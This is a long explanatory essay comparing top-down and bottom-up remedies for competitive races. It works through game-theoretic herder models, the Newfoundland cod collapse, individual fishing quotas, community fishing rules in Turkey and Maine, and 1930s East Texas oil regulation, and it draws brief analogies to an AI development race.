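# Top-down and bottom-up governance of competitive races: fisheries, energy, nuclear weapons and advanced AI

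## Competitive races and the two kinds of remedy

Public and private water producers pumped the coastal groundwater basins under part of the Los Angeles metropolitan area faster than nature refilled them. As the water level sank, salt water from the Pacific moved in. A producer that cut back alone would have given up water it could sell, while its neighbours kept pumping and salt water kept entering the basins. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) calls this a pumping race in *Governing the Commons*, and judges that the producers would have suffered a catastrophic economic loss if the ocean had flooded the basins.

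A competitive race is a contest in which each party gains by going faster or taking more, but all lose if everyone does so. Examples include fleets that empty a fishing ground and states that stockpile nuclear warheads against each other. Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that companies are in such a race when they shorten the testing of new systems to keep pace with rivals.

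An externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, underlies such a race. The producer keeps all the water it pumps, but everyone over the basin shares the resulting salt contamination. A groundwater basin is also a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep users out and each user depletes it. A user can therefore be a free rider, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself.

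### Three races and two routes out

Kristian Rönn, an entrepreneur who once worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has tried to explain competition over fisheries, nuclear weapons and AI with one theory, set out in his book *The Darwinian Trap* (Penguin Random House, 2024). *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, his summary of the book's first part, describes three races. In the race for resources, people went from stone axes that took days to fell a tree to machines that do it in seconds. Because resources are finite, people also compete to control them, and in this race for power their weapons went from stone axes to nuclear bombs. The current race is for intelligence, with the United States and China on opposing sides. Rönn thinks it is the most dangerous of the three because advanced AI could help its owners invent further weapons.

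The three races overlap. In *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, the host pointed out that military strength has long followed economic strength, so a state that eases off in the race for resources also weakens itself in the race for power. Rönn agreed. He traces all three races to natural selection, which favors whatever survives the next round, regardless of what happens later. The trap follows from the payoffs alone, so it doesn't depend on how well the biology applies to companies and states. Rönn credits self-interest in free markets with lifting billions of people out of poverty, but he objects to competition when a firm's measure of success, usually profit, leaves out things such as the health of its workers.

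For the ways out, Rönn starts from a list by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak of five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve. Rönn sets three of them aside as too small in reach: help among relatives, favours returned between two partners, and mutual support inside tight groups. Two remain. One is rules backed by force, where a dominant actor punishes whoever breaks them. The other is reputation, where everyone else shuns a party known for bad behaviour. Reputation can bite, he argues, because nobody makes an advanced chip or a nuclear weapon alone, and a supplier or investor who refuses to cooperate can stop the work. (He has a commercial interest here. According to Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), he runs Lucid Computing, a company that develops technology to monitor the location of export-controlled AI chips.)

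Rönn has proposed a forecasting market to measure reputation. He prefers reputation to world government because a world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could become a tyranny. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a state that makes everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones. Still, he concludes that the world needs both mechanisms, and he has worked to influence laws such as the European Union's AI Act. He says much less about what each mechanism should do.

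In a top-down, or centralised, remedy, one authority sets the rule, checks compliance and punishes breaches. In a bottom-up, or decentralised, remedy, the parties restrain themselves and each other through trade, contract, community rules, reputation or mutual threat. This second category is broader than the reputation mechanism Rönn describes and includes the returned favours he sets aside. The broader category seems right for races with few competitors, such as two nuclear powers.

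### The herder game

A small game lets us compare the remedies numerically. It comes from *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of Ostrom's book, where she turns the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the "tragedy of the commons" into a table of profits. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals through the season. A herder who restrains himself grazes half that number, while one who grabs grazes as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. Each cell lists herder A's profit first and herder B's second.

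| | B restrains | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A grabs** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shows restraint, A earns 11 by grabbing and 10 by restraint. If B grabs, A earns 0 by grabbing and loses 1 by restraint. Grabbing is better for A by exactly 1 whatever B does, which in game theory makes it the dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. Both therefore grab to gain that extra 1 and earn nothing, when each would have earned 10 if both had shown restraint.

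The table also shows the size of the externality. When A switches from restraint to grabbing, B's profit falls from 10 to −1 if B is restraining and from 11 to 0 if B is grabbing. Either way, A gains 1 and B loses 11. A game in which each player does best to defect, but both would prefer that neither did, is a prisoner's dilemma.

Talking does not help if promises cannot be enforced, because a herder who believes his neighbour's promise still earns more by grazing extra animals. Ostrom disagrees with readers who conclude from this that herders can never escape the dilemma. People who share a pasture can often change their own rules, unlike the prisoners in the original story, whose rules are set by the district attorney.

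### Fines from a central authority

Hardin's own answer was coercion from outside. Suppose an authority imposes a fine F on anyone it believes to have grabbed. It fines a real grabber with probability y and, by mistake, an innocent herder with probability x. If the neighbour restrains, a herder can expect 10 − Fx from restraint and 11 − Fy from grabbing. If the neighbour grabs, the two figures are −1 − Fx and −Fy. In both cases restraint pays only if

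F(y − x) > 1.

The left side is the extra fine that a guilty herder can expect compared with an innocent one, and the right side is the profit from grabbing. If the authority makes no mistakes (y = 1, x = 0), a fine of 2 is more than enough. A lone grabber would keep 9, while restraint earns 10, so both herders restrain.

Ostrom then considers an authority that makes mistakes, fining herders who restrain with probability x = 0.3 and those who grab with probability y = 0.7. The same fine of 2 now raises the expected penalty for grabbing by only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, less than the 1 a herder gains by grabbing. Against a neighbour who restrains, grabbing earns 9.6 and restraint 9.4, so both herders grab, and after fines each ends the season at −1.4, worse off than with no authority. A fine of 3 would narrowly work, since 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and restraint would earn 9.1 against 8.9 for lone grabbing. Ostrom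 keeps the fine at 2 and asks how accurate the authority would have to be. If it is equally accurate about the guilty and the innocent, the same inequality requires it to be right more than 75% of the time.

A larger fine can make up for bad information to a degree, but innocent herders also have to pay it. With x at 0.3, a fine of about 34 would cost a restrained herder more on average than the 10 he earns from the meadow. If the authority fines the innocent as often as the guilty, y − x is zero and no fine will work, however large.

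Ostrom thinks that real authorities make such mistakes more often than their advocates suppose. An authority may also misjudge how many animals the meadow can feed, and her game leaves out the cost of running the authority. Her real-world example is the nationalisation of village forests in several poor countries. Some governments wrote elaborate rules but hired too few foresters to enforce them, and paid them so badly that many took bribes. As a result, forests that villagers had guarded became open to anyone.

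### Restraint without an authority

Herders who meet on the same meadow every season can deter each other from grabbing themselves. Each can threaten to restrain himself only as long as the other does, and to grab as much as he can in every season after a single breach. The strength of this threat depends on the weight d that a herder gives to next season's profit relative to this season's. If d is 0.5, a unit of profit next season counts half as much as a unit now. The weight reflects both the herder's patience and the chance that there will be a next season.

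Steady restraint is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, or 10/(1 − d). A breach brings 11 now and nothing afterwards. Restraint therefore holds if 10/(1 − d) is at least 11, which requires d to be at least 1/11. This is a very mild condition, because a herder need only value next year's profit at about 9% of this year's.

This condition is mild because Ostrom's payoffs make the temptation small. If a lone grabber earned 100 instead of 11, d would have to be at least 0.9. The condition also assumes that breaches are always detected. If bad weather could also explain a poor season, so that a herder recognises a breach only with probability q, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 10q). With q at 0.1, d must be at least 0.5. With q at zero, d would have to be 1, meaning that herders value the future as much as the present. People who might not be there to see the future never value it quite that much, so cooperation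 collapses.

Cooperation also collapses if one round can decide the contest permanently. A herder who could buy the whole meadow with one season's extra profit has no later retaliation to fear. The effect depends on what the parties believe. If two AI developers each think that the first to build a far superior system would gain a permanent lead, they will see little value in a reputation for patience, even if both are wrong.

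Repeated play has other weaknesses. If both herders know which season will be the last, neither has a reason to restrain himself in it. Neither can then deter grabbing in the season before by threatening to retaliate in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season. If the threat is to grab for ever, one false alarm permanently ends cooperation between two honest herders. Milder threats allow cooperation to recover after a mistake but deter less. Repetition also makes restraint possible but not certain, because if each herder expects the other to grab every season, his best reply is to do the same.

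That last weakness leads to a different game, the assurance game, in which each party restrains itself if sure that the other will. The original table becomes an assurance game if the lone grabber's profit falls from 11 to 9, perhaps because buyers pay less for animals from a ruined meadow. A herder then does best to restrain if the neighbour restrains, earning 10 instead of 9, but still does best to grab if the neighbour grabs. With these numbers, "sure" means a probability of at least one half, because below that the risk of ending up with −1 outweighs the extra unit of profit. When d is high enough, repeated play turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the herders choose between "restrain until betrayed" and "always grab", either strategy is stable once both follow it, but both are better off with the first.

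The distinction matters for policy because in an assurance game it may be enough to let each side see what the other is doing, without punishing anyone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a party that sees its neighbour holding back still does best by grabbing, which will bring in 11. Real races are often hard to classify, because the parties have reason to hide what they would do if they felt safe. Rönn notes that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos believed they were racing Germany. Proof that Germany was not close to a bomb might have been enough to stop those who would have preferred a world without one, but it would have given anyone who wanted to be the bomb's sole owner a reason to carry on.

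Ostrom proposes a contract instead of the authority. Before any animals reach the meadow, the herders agree on a limit and on an outsider to enforce it, at a cost e that they split. If either vetoes the deal, both earn 0, as in the unregulated meadow, so the only terms both will accept are equal shares of the grazing and the cost. Each then earns 10 − e/2, and the contract is worth signing if e is below 20. Under the error-prone authority with its fine of 3, each herder earned 9.1, assuming the authority cost nothing to run. The contract does better than that if e is below 1.8.

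She expects enforcement to be cheap because herders who return every year know the meadow, see one another's animals, and have an interest in reporting cheats. A regulator has to hire inspectors and make sure they do their job. The enforcer may be a court or a private arbitrator of the kind many businesses use.

Ostrom does not claim that the contract always works. Herders can misjudge how much grazing the meadow can support, their monitoring of one another can fail, and the enforcer can break its word. A two-player game also leaves out the problem of herders who don't sign. A contract binds only its signatories, so a third herder could free ride on the restraint of the other two, and unanimous consent is hard to get among a hundred herders.

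### Setting the rule, checking and punishing

In each of these arrangements, somebody sets the limit, somebody checks whether the herders keep to it, and somebody punishes those who do not. Arms-control specialists call the checking verification, meaning how one party makes sure that another is keeping an agreement. The same party need not do all three tasks.

| Arrangement | Sets the rule | Checks | Punishes |
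|---|---|---|---|
| Fines on the meadow | Authority | Authority | Authority |
| Repeated play | Herders | Herders | Herders, by grabbing in return |
| Contract with a court behind it | Herders | Herders | Court |
| Public limit with private inspectors | Authority | Hired inspectors | Authority |

The remedy in the first row is fully central, and the one in the second is fully decentralised. The other two are combined remedies, which give some tasks to a central authority and the rest to other parties. Drawing on other researchers' case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems, Ostrom holds that successful institutions for shared resources often mix public and private elements. Markets also divide the tasks. When the meadow is split into two private plots, a government draws the boundary and courts defend it, while each owner decides how many animals to keep.

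Splitting the tasks also helps to show which one failed. The authority that fined herders 2 units had the power to punish and, by assumption, knew the right limit, but it was bad at checking whether herders kept to it. A higher fine would not have improved its information. Reports from neighbours could have raised y, the chance of catching the guilty, but also x, the chance of fining the innocent, if herders used them to settle old scores.

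### The same rule at two scales

Whether a remedy counts as central depends on which competitors one considers. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rönn gave the example of a national fishing quota. Fishermen obey it because the state can fine or imprison them, so the problem is solved among fishermen. But the state competes with other states, and no police force has authority over them all, so the quota has moved the race from fishermen to states.

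Two villages that share a large meadow may each have a flawless authority over their own herders and still play the original game against each other. Each village's limit binds only its own herders, so a village that sets a low limit while the other sets a high one ends up with the −1. If the villages keep loosening their limits for fear of losing ground, they are in a race to the bottom, in which rivals successively weaken their standards. Rönn expects such a race in AI law and warns that some countries may strip away safety rules to attract AI companies, much as tax havens attract capital with low taxes.

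States can sign contracts with each other, but they usually lack the outside enforcer that Ostrom's contract relies on. Rönn said on Clearer Thinking that national climate pledges have no real enforcement behind them, though he thought they had done some good by steering investors and pressing suppliers. He regards the European Union as a partial exception, because its members voluntarily gave up some sovereignty for access to a single market, which they valued more. The United Nations has never been able to offer such a reward.

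Rutt proposed a decentralised alternative, in which a treaty would require every state to let anyone inspect any site that is not a private home and publish the findings. Rönn liked the openness but feared that some governments would take the duty less seriously over time, for the sake of national security or a competitive edge, and thought a central enforcer would still be necessary. Rutt answered that the other states could enforce the agreement together by cutting off all trade with any state that broke it. But this punishment has its own free-rider problem, because an embargo is costly to whoever imposes it and each state would rather leave it to the others.

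Polycentric governance is governance by many decision centres at several levels, each with some independence. A town, a court, a regional agency and an association of users may each hold part of the authority over one resource, and none of them commands all the others.

The Los Angeles groundwater basins came to be governed this way. Water producers sued one another, negotiated settlements and set up public water enterprises, and two neighbouring basins adopted different arrangements. In the 1980s William Blomquist, one of Ostrom's doctoral students, checked whether the institutions she had studied as a graduate student had lasted. Ostrom reports that he found them still operating effectively and the basins in much better physical condition.

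## Fisheries: government quotas, tradable rights and community rules

European trawlers fished heavily for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in the 1960s. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 139,000 tonnes by 1978. On 1 January 1977 Canada claimed the fish within 200 nautical miles of its coast. This gave one government control over nearly the whole stock, but Canada still closed the fishery in 1992.

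### How Canada overestimated its cod

Each year government scientists estimated the size of the stock, and the fisheries minister then set a total allowable catch, the tonnage the whole fishery could take. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, reports that the target was about 16% of the fish large enough to catch. If scientists estimate that there are 1 million tonnes of these fish when there are only 500,000, a limit of 160,000 tonnes would remove 32% of them instead of 16%.

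The scientists estimated abundance mainly from research vessel surveys and from the commercial trawlers' catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. They assumed that this catch rate was proportional to the stock, but it rose while the stock was declining (Wiedenmann and Jensen, 2018). Trawler captains look for the densest shoals, so they can keep filling their nets long after the fish have vanished elsewhere.

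Inshore fishermen, who worked from small boats near the coast, complained in the mid-1980s that offshore trawlers were taking too much. In 1986 George Winters, who headed a division of the federal fisheries department, argued in an internal paper that his colleagues had overestimated the cod stock since 1977 because they relied too much on trawler catch rates. According to Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, the department's scientific committee then conceded that fishing mortality had been about double the target. But that autumn's research survey produced an extremely high count, which implied more growth than a cod stock could manage in one year. The department used the count anyway, and it may have persuaded officials that nothing was wrong.

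Even with better estimates, ministers set catch limits higher than the target required, because they also wanted to protect jobs. In January 1989 scientists advised that meeting the target would require a limit of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses". For 1991 the scientists calculated that the target required a limit of 100,000 tonnes, but also advised that there was no need to reach it that year. A committee of government and industry representatives then considered only higher figures, and the minister chose 190,000. Boats caught about 150,000 tonnes, so by then the limit was too high to restrain the fleet as a whole.

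Canada also did not control all the boats that fished the stock. Part of the stock migrates across the 200-mile line, and Canada estimated that foreign fleets caught 48,900 tonnes beyond it in 1991. An international organisation had declared a moratorium in that area, but compliance was voluntary and members could object to its decisions.

On 2 July 1992 the government stopped commercial fishing for northern cod. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the spawning stock had fallen to 1% of its estimated peak, and the closure cost nearly 30,000 people in the province their jobs. The government expected the moratorium to last two years, but it lasted until 2024. Hutchings and colleagues point out that reopening after two years would have required the spawning stock to grow by at least 126% a year, when published estimates suggested 9% to 19%.

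Scientists still disagree about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. Hutchings and colleagues blame overfishing and accuse the department of playing down the evidence for it. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) attributes the wider collapse of the ecosystem to both extreme cold and overfishing, and estimates that cod deaths from natural causes rose sharply around 1992. Another study, *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, cautions that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data. Even if cold water contributed, it would not excuse the catch limits, because a stock that might suffer a bad year needs a larger safety margin.

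The same assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 70% probability that it is in what the department calls the healthy zone. In June the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the commercial limit would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The campaign group Oceans North (2026) objected that the increase put the stock's long-term future at risk. Findings by the department's own scientists give this objection some support. They warn that they have repeatedly lowered the thresholds for "healthy", so the stock's status has improved more than the quantity of fish alone would justify. They also projected a 44% chance that the spawning stock would shrink by 2029 if people caught about 64,000 tonnes a year. The new limit implies roughly that total if other catches, such as recreational fishing, stay at the level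 authorised for 2025.

### Why a catch limit starts a race

Even a correct catch limit leaves fishermen with a reason to hurry. Suppose ten identical boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes, each catches 10 tonnes a day, and the season closes once the fleet reaches the limit. The season then lasts ten days and each boat lands 100 tonnes. If one owner buys a bigger engine and doubles his daily catch, the season lasts about nine days, and he lands 182 tonnes while the others land 91 each. If they all buy bigger engines, the season lasts five days and each boat is back at 100 tonnes, with an engine to pay for. The limit has protected the fish, but the owners are in the same position as the herders who both grabbed.

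By the early 1990s, this race had cut the Alaskan halibut season on the main grounds to two or three openings a year, each about 24 hours long. A crew that stayed in port because of a storm could lose a large part of its annual income. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, list the usual problems with such races: oversized boats, more danger at sea, and so much fish arriving at once that much of it is frozen or canned. Regulators also find it harder to stop a fast fleet at the catch limit.

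### How individual quotas remove the reason to hurry

In the 1970s the economist Francis Christy proposed dividing the catch limit among the fishermen. The government still decides that the fleet may catch 1,000 tonnes, but each of the ten owners now holds a right to 10% of it. An owner who buys a bigger engine still lands 100 tonnes, so the engine only adds to his costs. His neighbour's bigger engine doesn't reduce his share, so he can wait out a storm or hold back until prices rise.

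In many fisheries, owners can also sell their shares, which are then called individual transferable quotas. Suppose fish sells for $4,000 a tonne, and one owner spends $3,000 to catch a tonne while another spends $2,000. The first earns $1,000 a tonne by fishing and the second would earn $2,000, so both gain if the first sells the right to catch a tonne for $1,500, and the total catch stays the same. This is similar to cap and trade for pollution. One difference, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, is that fishing quotas are usually percentages held for many years, which suits stocks that vary naturally.

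A percentage also gives its holder a stake in the fish stock. If the stock recovers and the government raises the limit to 1,200 tonnes, a 10% share is worth 120 tonnes instead of 100. But the stake is too small to prevent cheating. An owner with a 10% share who secretly lands an extra 10 tonnes keeps all the proceeds but bears only 10% of the damage to future catches, so someone still has to monitor landings at the dock.

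British Columbia introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1991, four years before Alaska, which allows a rough comparison. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, cites earlier research which found that British Columbian halibut sold for 15% more than Alaskan halibut before the change and 70% more after it. Wholesalers sold 94% of the British Columbian catch fresh, up from 42%, while Alaskan halibut was still being frozen. After Alaska adopted quotas in 1995, its season lengthened to about eight months.

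### Do the quotas work?

Halibut might be an unusually good case. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) is the broadest test, using records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By this definition, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003. The proportion was about half as high among the 121 fisheries with individual transferable quotas as among the rest.

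This gap could exist because governments gave quotas to fisheries that were already in better shape. Most of the 121 quota fisheries were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore matched quota fisheries with others that resembled them in ecosystem, genus or species. Among fisheries without quotas, the share that had collapsed grew by about 0.5 percentage points a year. Each year under quotas reduced the probability of collapse by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, roughly enough to cancel that trend. They also compared each fishery with itself before and after the change, which removes any permanent difference between fisheries, and found an even larger benefit. They estimate that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003.

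These checks do not separate the effect of tradable shares from that of other changes that tend to come with them. A government that introduces quotas often sets a stricter limit and polices landings more closely at the same time, and either might explain the result. The comparison group also included fisheries with hardly any regulation. The measure of collapse is crude too, because catches can fall when buyers lose interest in a species or when a regulator cuts the limit to let the stock recover. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that data on fish populations would have been better, but no worldwide database existed. A follow-up paper, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* (Costello, Lynham and colleagues, 2010), says that later research has both reinforced and challenged their finding.

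In *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith asked the narrower question of whether quotas slow the race. They paired each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares, a broader term that includes quotas held by groups, with a similar fishery that had not. They then compared how the timing of the catch changed in each pair. This design removes the effect of anything that influenced both fisheries equally, such as a general rise in fuel prices. They found that fishermen with catch shares took, on average, about one month longer to land 80% of the year's catch.

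In a few fisheries the season became shorter. In New England, for example, the season lengthened for cod but shortened for haddock, according to Birkenbach's dissertation, *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018). This is probably because the same boats catch several species, and a captain may catch the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones. In the later study of prices in the same 39 fisheries, Birkenbach and colleagues found mixed results, with prices rising mostly where there was a good market for fresh fish.

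The evidence that quotas slow the race seems stronger than the evidence that they save fish. Slower fishing can help save fish by making catch limits easier to enforce, because a regulator has more time to add up landings over eight months than over 24 hours. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that favours catch shares, cites a federal study in which fleets with catch shares exceeded their limits only twice.

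### Who gets the quota?

Many fishermen oppose catch shares because of who benefits. The Alaskan halibut programme gave the first shares free to people who had owned or leased boats in certain years. Deckhands on those boats received nothing, and anyone who wanted to start fishing later had to buy or rent a share. Trading then tends to move quotas from small boats to large firms, and a harbour can lose jobs when its boat owners sell their quotas. Economists count retiring surplus boats as a saving, but Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith concede that it may not benefit the community.

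Supporters reply that a government can design the programme to limit concentration. Alaska caps the amount of halibut quota that one person may hold and requires most buyers to be on board when the fish are caught. Birkenbach notes that the Pacific groundfish programme has measures to prevent the consolidation that occurred in New England. These restrictions block some of the trades that would make fishing cheaper. They also do little about the first allocation, a political decision about who deserves a valuable asset. A government could auction the shares or reserve some for communities, but it would then face more resistance from the boat owners whose consent it usually needs.

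### Drawing lots at Alanya

About a hundred fishermen worked the inshore waters of Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, in boats with crews of two or three. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Ostrom tells their story in *Governing the Commons*, drawing on fieldwork by the ecologist Fikret Berkes. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade experimenting before they settled on these rules:

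1. Every September they list all the licensed fishermen, whether or not they belong to the cooperative.
2. They name and list the usable fishing spots, spaced far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish from the next.
3. The fishermen draw lots for their starting places.
4. From September to January each boat moves one spot east every day. From January to May it moves one spot west.

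The change of direction matters because the fish migrate along the coast one way in autumn and back in spring. The rotation gives every boat a similar chance at them.

The fishermen enforce the rules almost entirely by themselves. A fisherman is most tempted to cheat on a day when he has a poor spot and wants to use a good one. But the man whose turn it is at the good spot has every reason to be there at dawn, so he will catch the intruder simply by going to work. The others will back his complaint because they want the same protection when their turn comes. In the terms of the herder game, a cheat is almost certain to be caught, an innocent man is very unlikely to be blamed, and nobody has to pay an inspector. Ostrom reports that the few disputes were usually settled in the coffeehouse.

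The rotation ended the fights and the race for places, but it did not limit the total catch. The number of spots limits how many nets can be in the water, which may be enough for some stocks. Still, Alanya is better evidence that fishermen can share a fishery peacefully than that they can prevent overfishing.

### The lobster harbours of Maine

Lobster fishermen in Maine restrict who may fish. The anthropologist James Acheson, in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988), describes how the fishermen of each harbour treated the nearby waters as their own, although state law gave them no such right. A newcomer had to win the group's acceptance. If someone set traps in another harbour's territory, the locals might first tie a knot around his buoy as a warning. If he persisted, they cut his traps loose, and he lost the gear.

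Acheson found that fishermen caught more and larger lobsters in territories where locals strictly controlled entry than in those shared by neighbouring harbours. His comparison was observational, so better fishing grounds could explain some of the difference. The system also relied on illegally destroying other people's property, and it could exclude people just because they came from elsewhere.

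State law added to the harbours' own rules by setting minimum and maximum sizes for lobsters and protecting egg-bearing females. In 1995 Maine also divided the coast into zones, where elected councils of lobstermen can propose limits on traps. If two-thirds of the licence holders who vote approve a limit, the state makes it law and enforces it.

### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom compared communities that had managed a shared resource for generations, including Swiss pastures and Spanish irrigation systems, with others that had failed. Their rules varied widely, but the successful communities tended to share eight features, which she calls design principles.

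| Principle | What it means in a fishery |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Fishermen know who may fish and where |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The rotation follows the migration of the fish |
| A say for users | Most fishermen can take part in changing the rules |
| Monitoring | The monitors are fishermen or answer to them |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a warning, later ones cost more |
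| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A meeting in the coffeehouse is enough |
| Recognition by the state | Officials let fishermen make their own rules |
| Nested layers, for large resources | Harbours, zones and the state each have a role |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás tested the principles against 91 studies of communities that managed fisheries, forests, pastures and water in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They checked whether the principles were present where management succeeded and absent where it failed. They concluded that the evidence supported the principles well, but they split three of them in two. For example, they split the principle on boundaries because a fishery needs a boundary around its users and another around the fish, and can have either without the other.

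The review shows an association, and causation may run in both directions. A community that already gets along will find it easier to agree on rules and to punish gently. Researchers are also more likely to write about arrangements that lasted. Some scholars covered by the review objected that the list leaves out outside forces, such as markets, and that it may not apply beyond small groups.

Community rules are harder to establish and enforce in larger fisheries. Ostrom contrasts Alanya with Bodrum, another Turkish fishery, where small boats, larger trawlers and newcomers competed for the same fish and never agreed on common rules. She considers even Alanya's institutions fragile, partly because its boundaries are unclear. Northern cod would have been harder still to govern this way, because the stock ranges over hundreds of miles and inshore fishermen in Newfoundland could not keep Spanish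 trawlers away from it by cutting ropes.

How much people value the future also matters, as in the repeated herder game. A lobsterman who plans to leave his harbour to his children has more to lose from overfishing than a crew that can move to another coast when the fish run out. A government can also destroy local rules without meaning to. Ostrom writes that federal officials in Nova Scotia treated inshore waters as if anyone could fish there and imposed uniform regulations, although local fishermen had long had rules about who could set which gear where.

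### What each remedy needed from the others

Individual quotas would not have saved the northern cod if the government had still set the total too high. Canada's offshore companies had agreed in the early 1980s to try company quotas, known as enterprise allocations. Such quotas can remove a company's reason to race, but they cannot correct a stock estimate that is twice the true figure. Tradable rights depend on a public authority to set the limit, register the owners and penalize those who land too much. Owners may press for a cautious limit because their shares gain value as the stock recovers, but an owner in debt may press for a higher one.

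The authority, in turn, needed information fishermen had. Newfoundland's inshore crews knew that their catches were falling, and Winters found that those catches fell as the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock. The crews had no power over the catch limit, and when their association commissioned a report, officials dismissed it as superficial. Under Ostrom's principles, these fishermen would have taken part in monitoring, but the government would still have had to weigh their reports against those of the trawler companies, which were catching plenty of fish.

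Community rules needed less support from the state, but still some. Alanya's cooperative used a national law on local arrangements to justify its role, and the fishermen deposited their signed list of spots with the mayor and the local police. Costello and colleagues left community fishing rights out of their count because these usually cover much smaller areas than the catch records do, so their results cannot show whether such rights protect fish better or worse than tradable quotas.

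## Oil fields: the race to pump and the rules that slowed it

American courts treated oil much like fish, which belong to whoever lands them. Under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it flowed from beneath a neighbour's land. Gas and water under pressure push oil through porous rock towards any well drilled into the reservoir, so a producer who leaves oil in the ground may lose it to a neighbour's well.

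In *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, Libecap and Wiggins (1984) studied how producers dealt with this problem in five fields in Texas and Oklahoma. At Hendrick, in West Texas, companies drilled one well for every 10 acres in less than a year, at $57,000 a well, although one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly.

Pumping too fast also leaves oil behind. Dissolved gas keeps oil thin and helps drive it upwards. If many wells lower the pressure too quickly, the gas escapes, the oil thickens, and some of it stays trapped in the rock. In the 1920s a federal board estimated that competing producers recovered only 20–25% of the oil in a reservoir, and that controlled pumping could recover 85–90%. The estimate for controlled pumping was probably too high. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites a trade journal's 1957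 estimate of 44% recovery for fields run by a single operator.

### Two leaseholders over one reservoir

Suppose A and B each lease 80 acres over the same reservoir. With one well each, they would together produce 1,000,000 barrels, which sell for $1 each. Every additional well speeds up production but leaves another 100,000 barrels permanently underground. All wells produce the same amount of oil, and each costs $57,000, as wells did at Hendrick. The table lists A's profit first and B's second, in thousands of dollars.

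| | B drills one well | B drills two wells |
|---|---|---|
| **A drills one well** | 443, 443 | 243, 486 |
| **A drills two wells** | 486, 243 | 286, 286 |

Whatever B does, A earns $43,000 more with a second well. If B has one well, A's second well reduces B's output by 200,000 barrels, of which half flow to A and half stay in the rock. B has the same incentive, so both drill a second well. Together they are $314,000 worse off than with one well each, because they spend $114,000 on needless wells and lose $200,000 worth of oil. The threat of retaliation next season, which can restrain herders, is weaker here because a drained reservoir does not refill.

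### East Texas, 1930–35

In October 1930 a prospector named C. M. Joiner struck oil on a farm in East Texas. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*, the field was 43 miles long and the largest found so far. Small landowners owned much of the land above it, and by early 1933 more than 1,000 companies had drilled about 10,000 wells, including 27 on one acre in the town of Kilgore.

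The first oil from the field sold for $1.10 a barrel, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *East Texas Boomtown*. By August 1931 the Depression and the flood of new oil had pushed the price as low as two cents. Producers kept pumping because they had already paid for their wells, and selling for a few cents was better than losing the oil to a neighbour.

The Texas Railroad Commission, originally a railway regulator, was responsible for limiting oil production. It had one engineer and no geologists. In April 1931 it ordered a limit of 90,000 barrels a day, and opponents obtained a court injunction. That summer a federal court ruled in another case that Texas law let the Commission prevent physical waste of oil but not support oil prices.

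In August about 1,200 producers asked Governor Ross Sterling to declare martial law, and he sent soldiers to shut down the field. The Commission reopened it in September with a limit of 400,000 barrels a day and a quota of 225 barrels per well. The price rose to 85 cents almost overnight. But many operators pumped more than their quotas and smuggled the excess, known as "hot oil," across state lines. Like the foresters in Ostrom's example, many inspectors took bribes to ignore the violations, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

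Courts kept blocking the quotas. In 1932 injunctions stopped all 19 of the Commission's orders, and the U.S. Supreme Court found no military necessity for the limits Sterling had imposed. That November the legislature allowed the Commission to limit production to market demand. Even so, output peaked at more than a million barrels a day in May 1933, and the price fell to four cents a barrel.

Unlike Texas, the federal government could act against oil leaving the state. It banned interstate shipments of hot oil in 1933 as part of an industrial recovery law, and in February 1935 Congress passed the Connally Act. The Act, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bans interstate shipments of oil produced beyond what the state of origin permits. Officials can require shippers to obtain a certificate that their oil is legal. Offenders face a fine of up to $2,000, up to six months in prison, or both, and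 the government can seize the oil.

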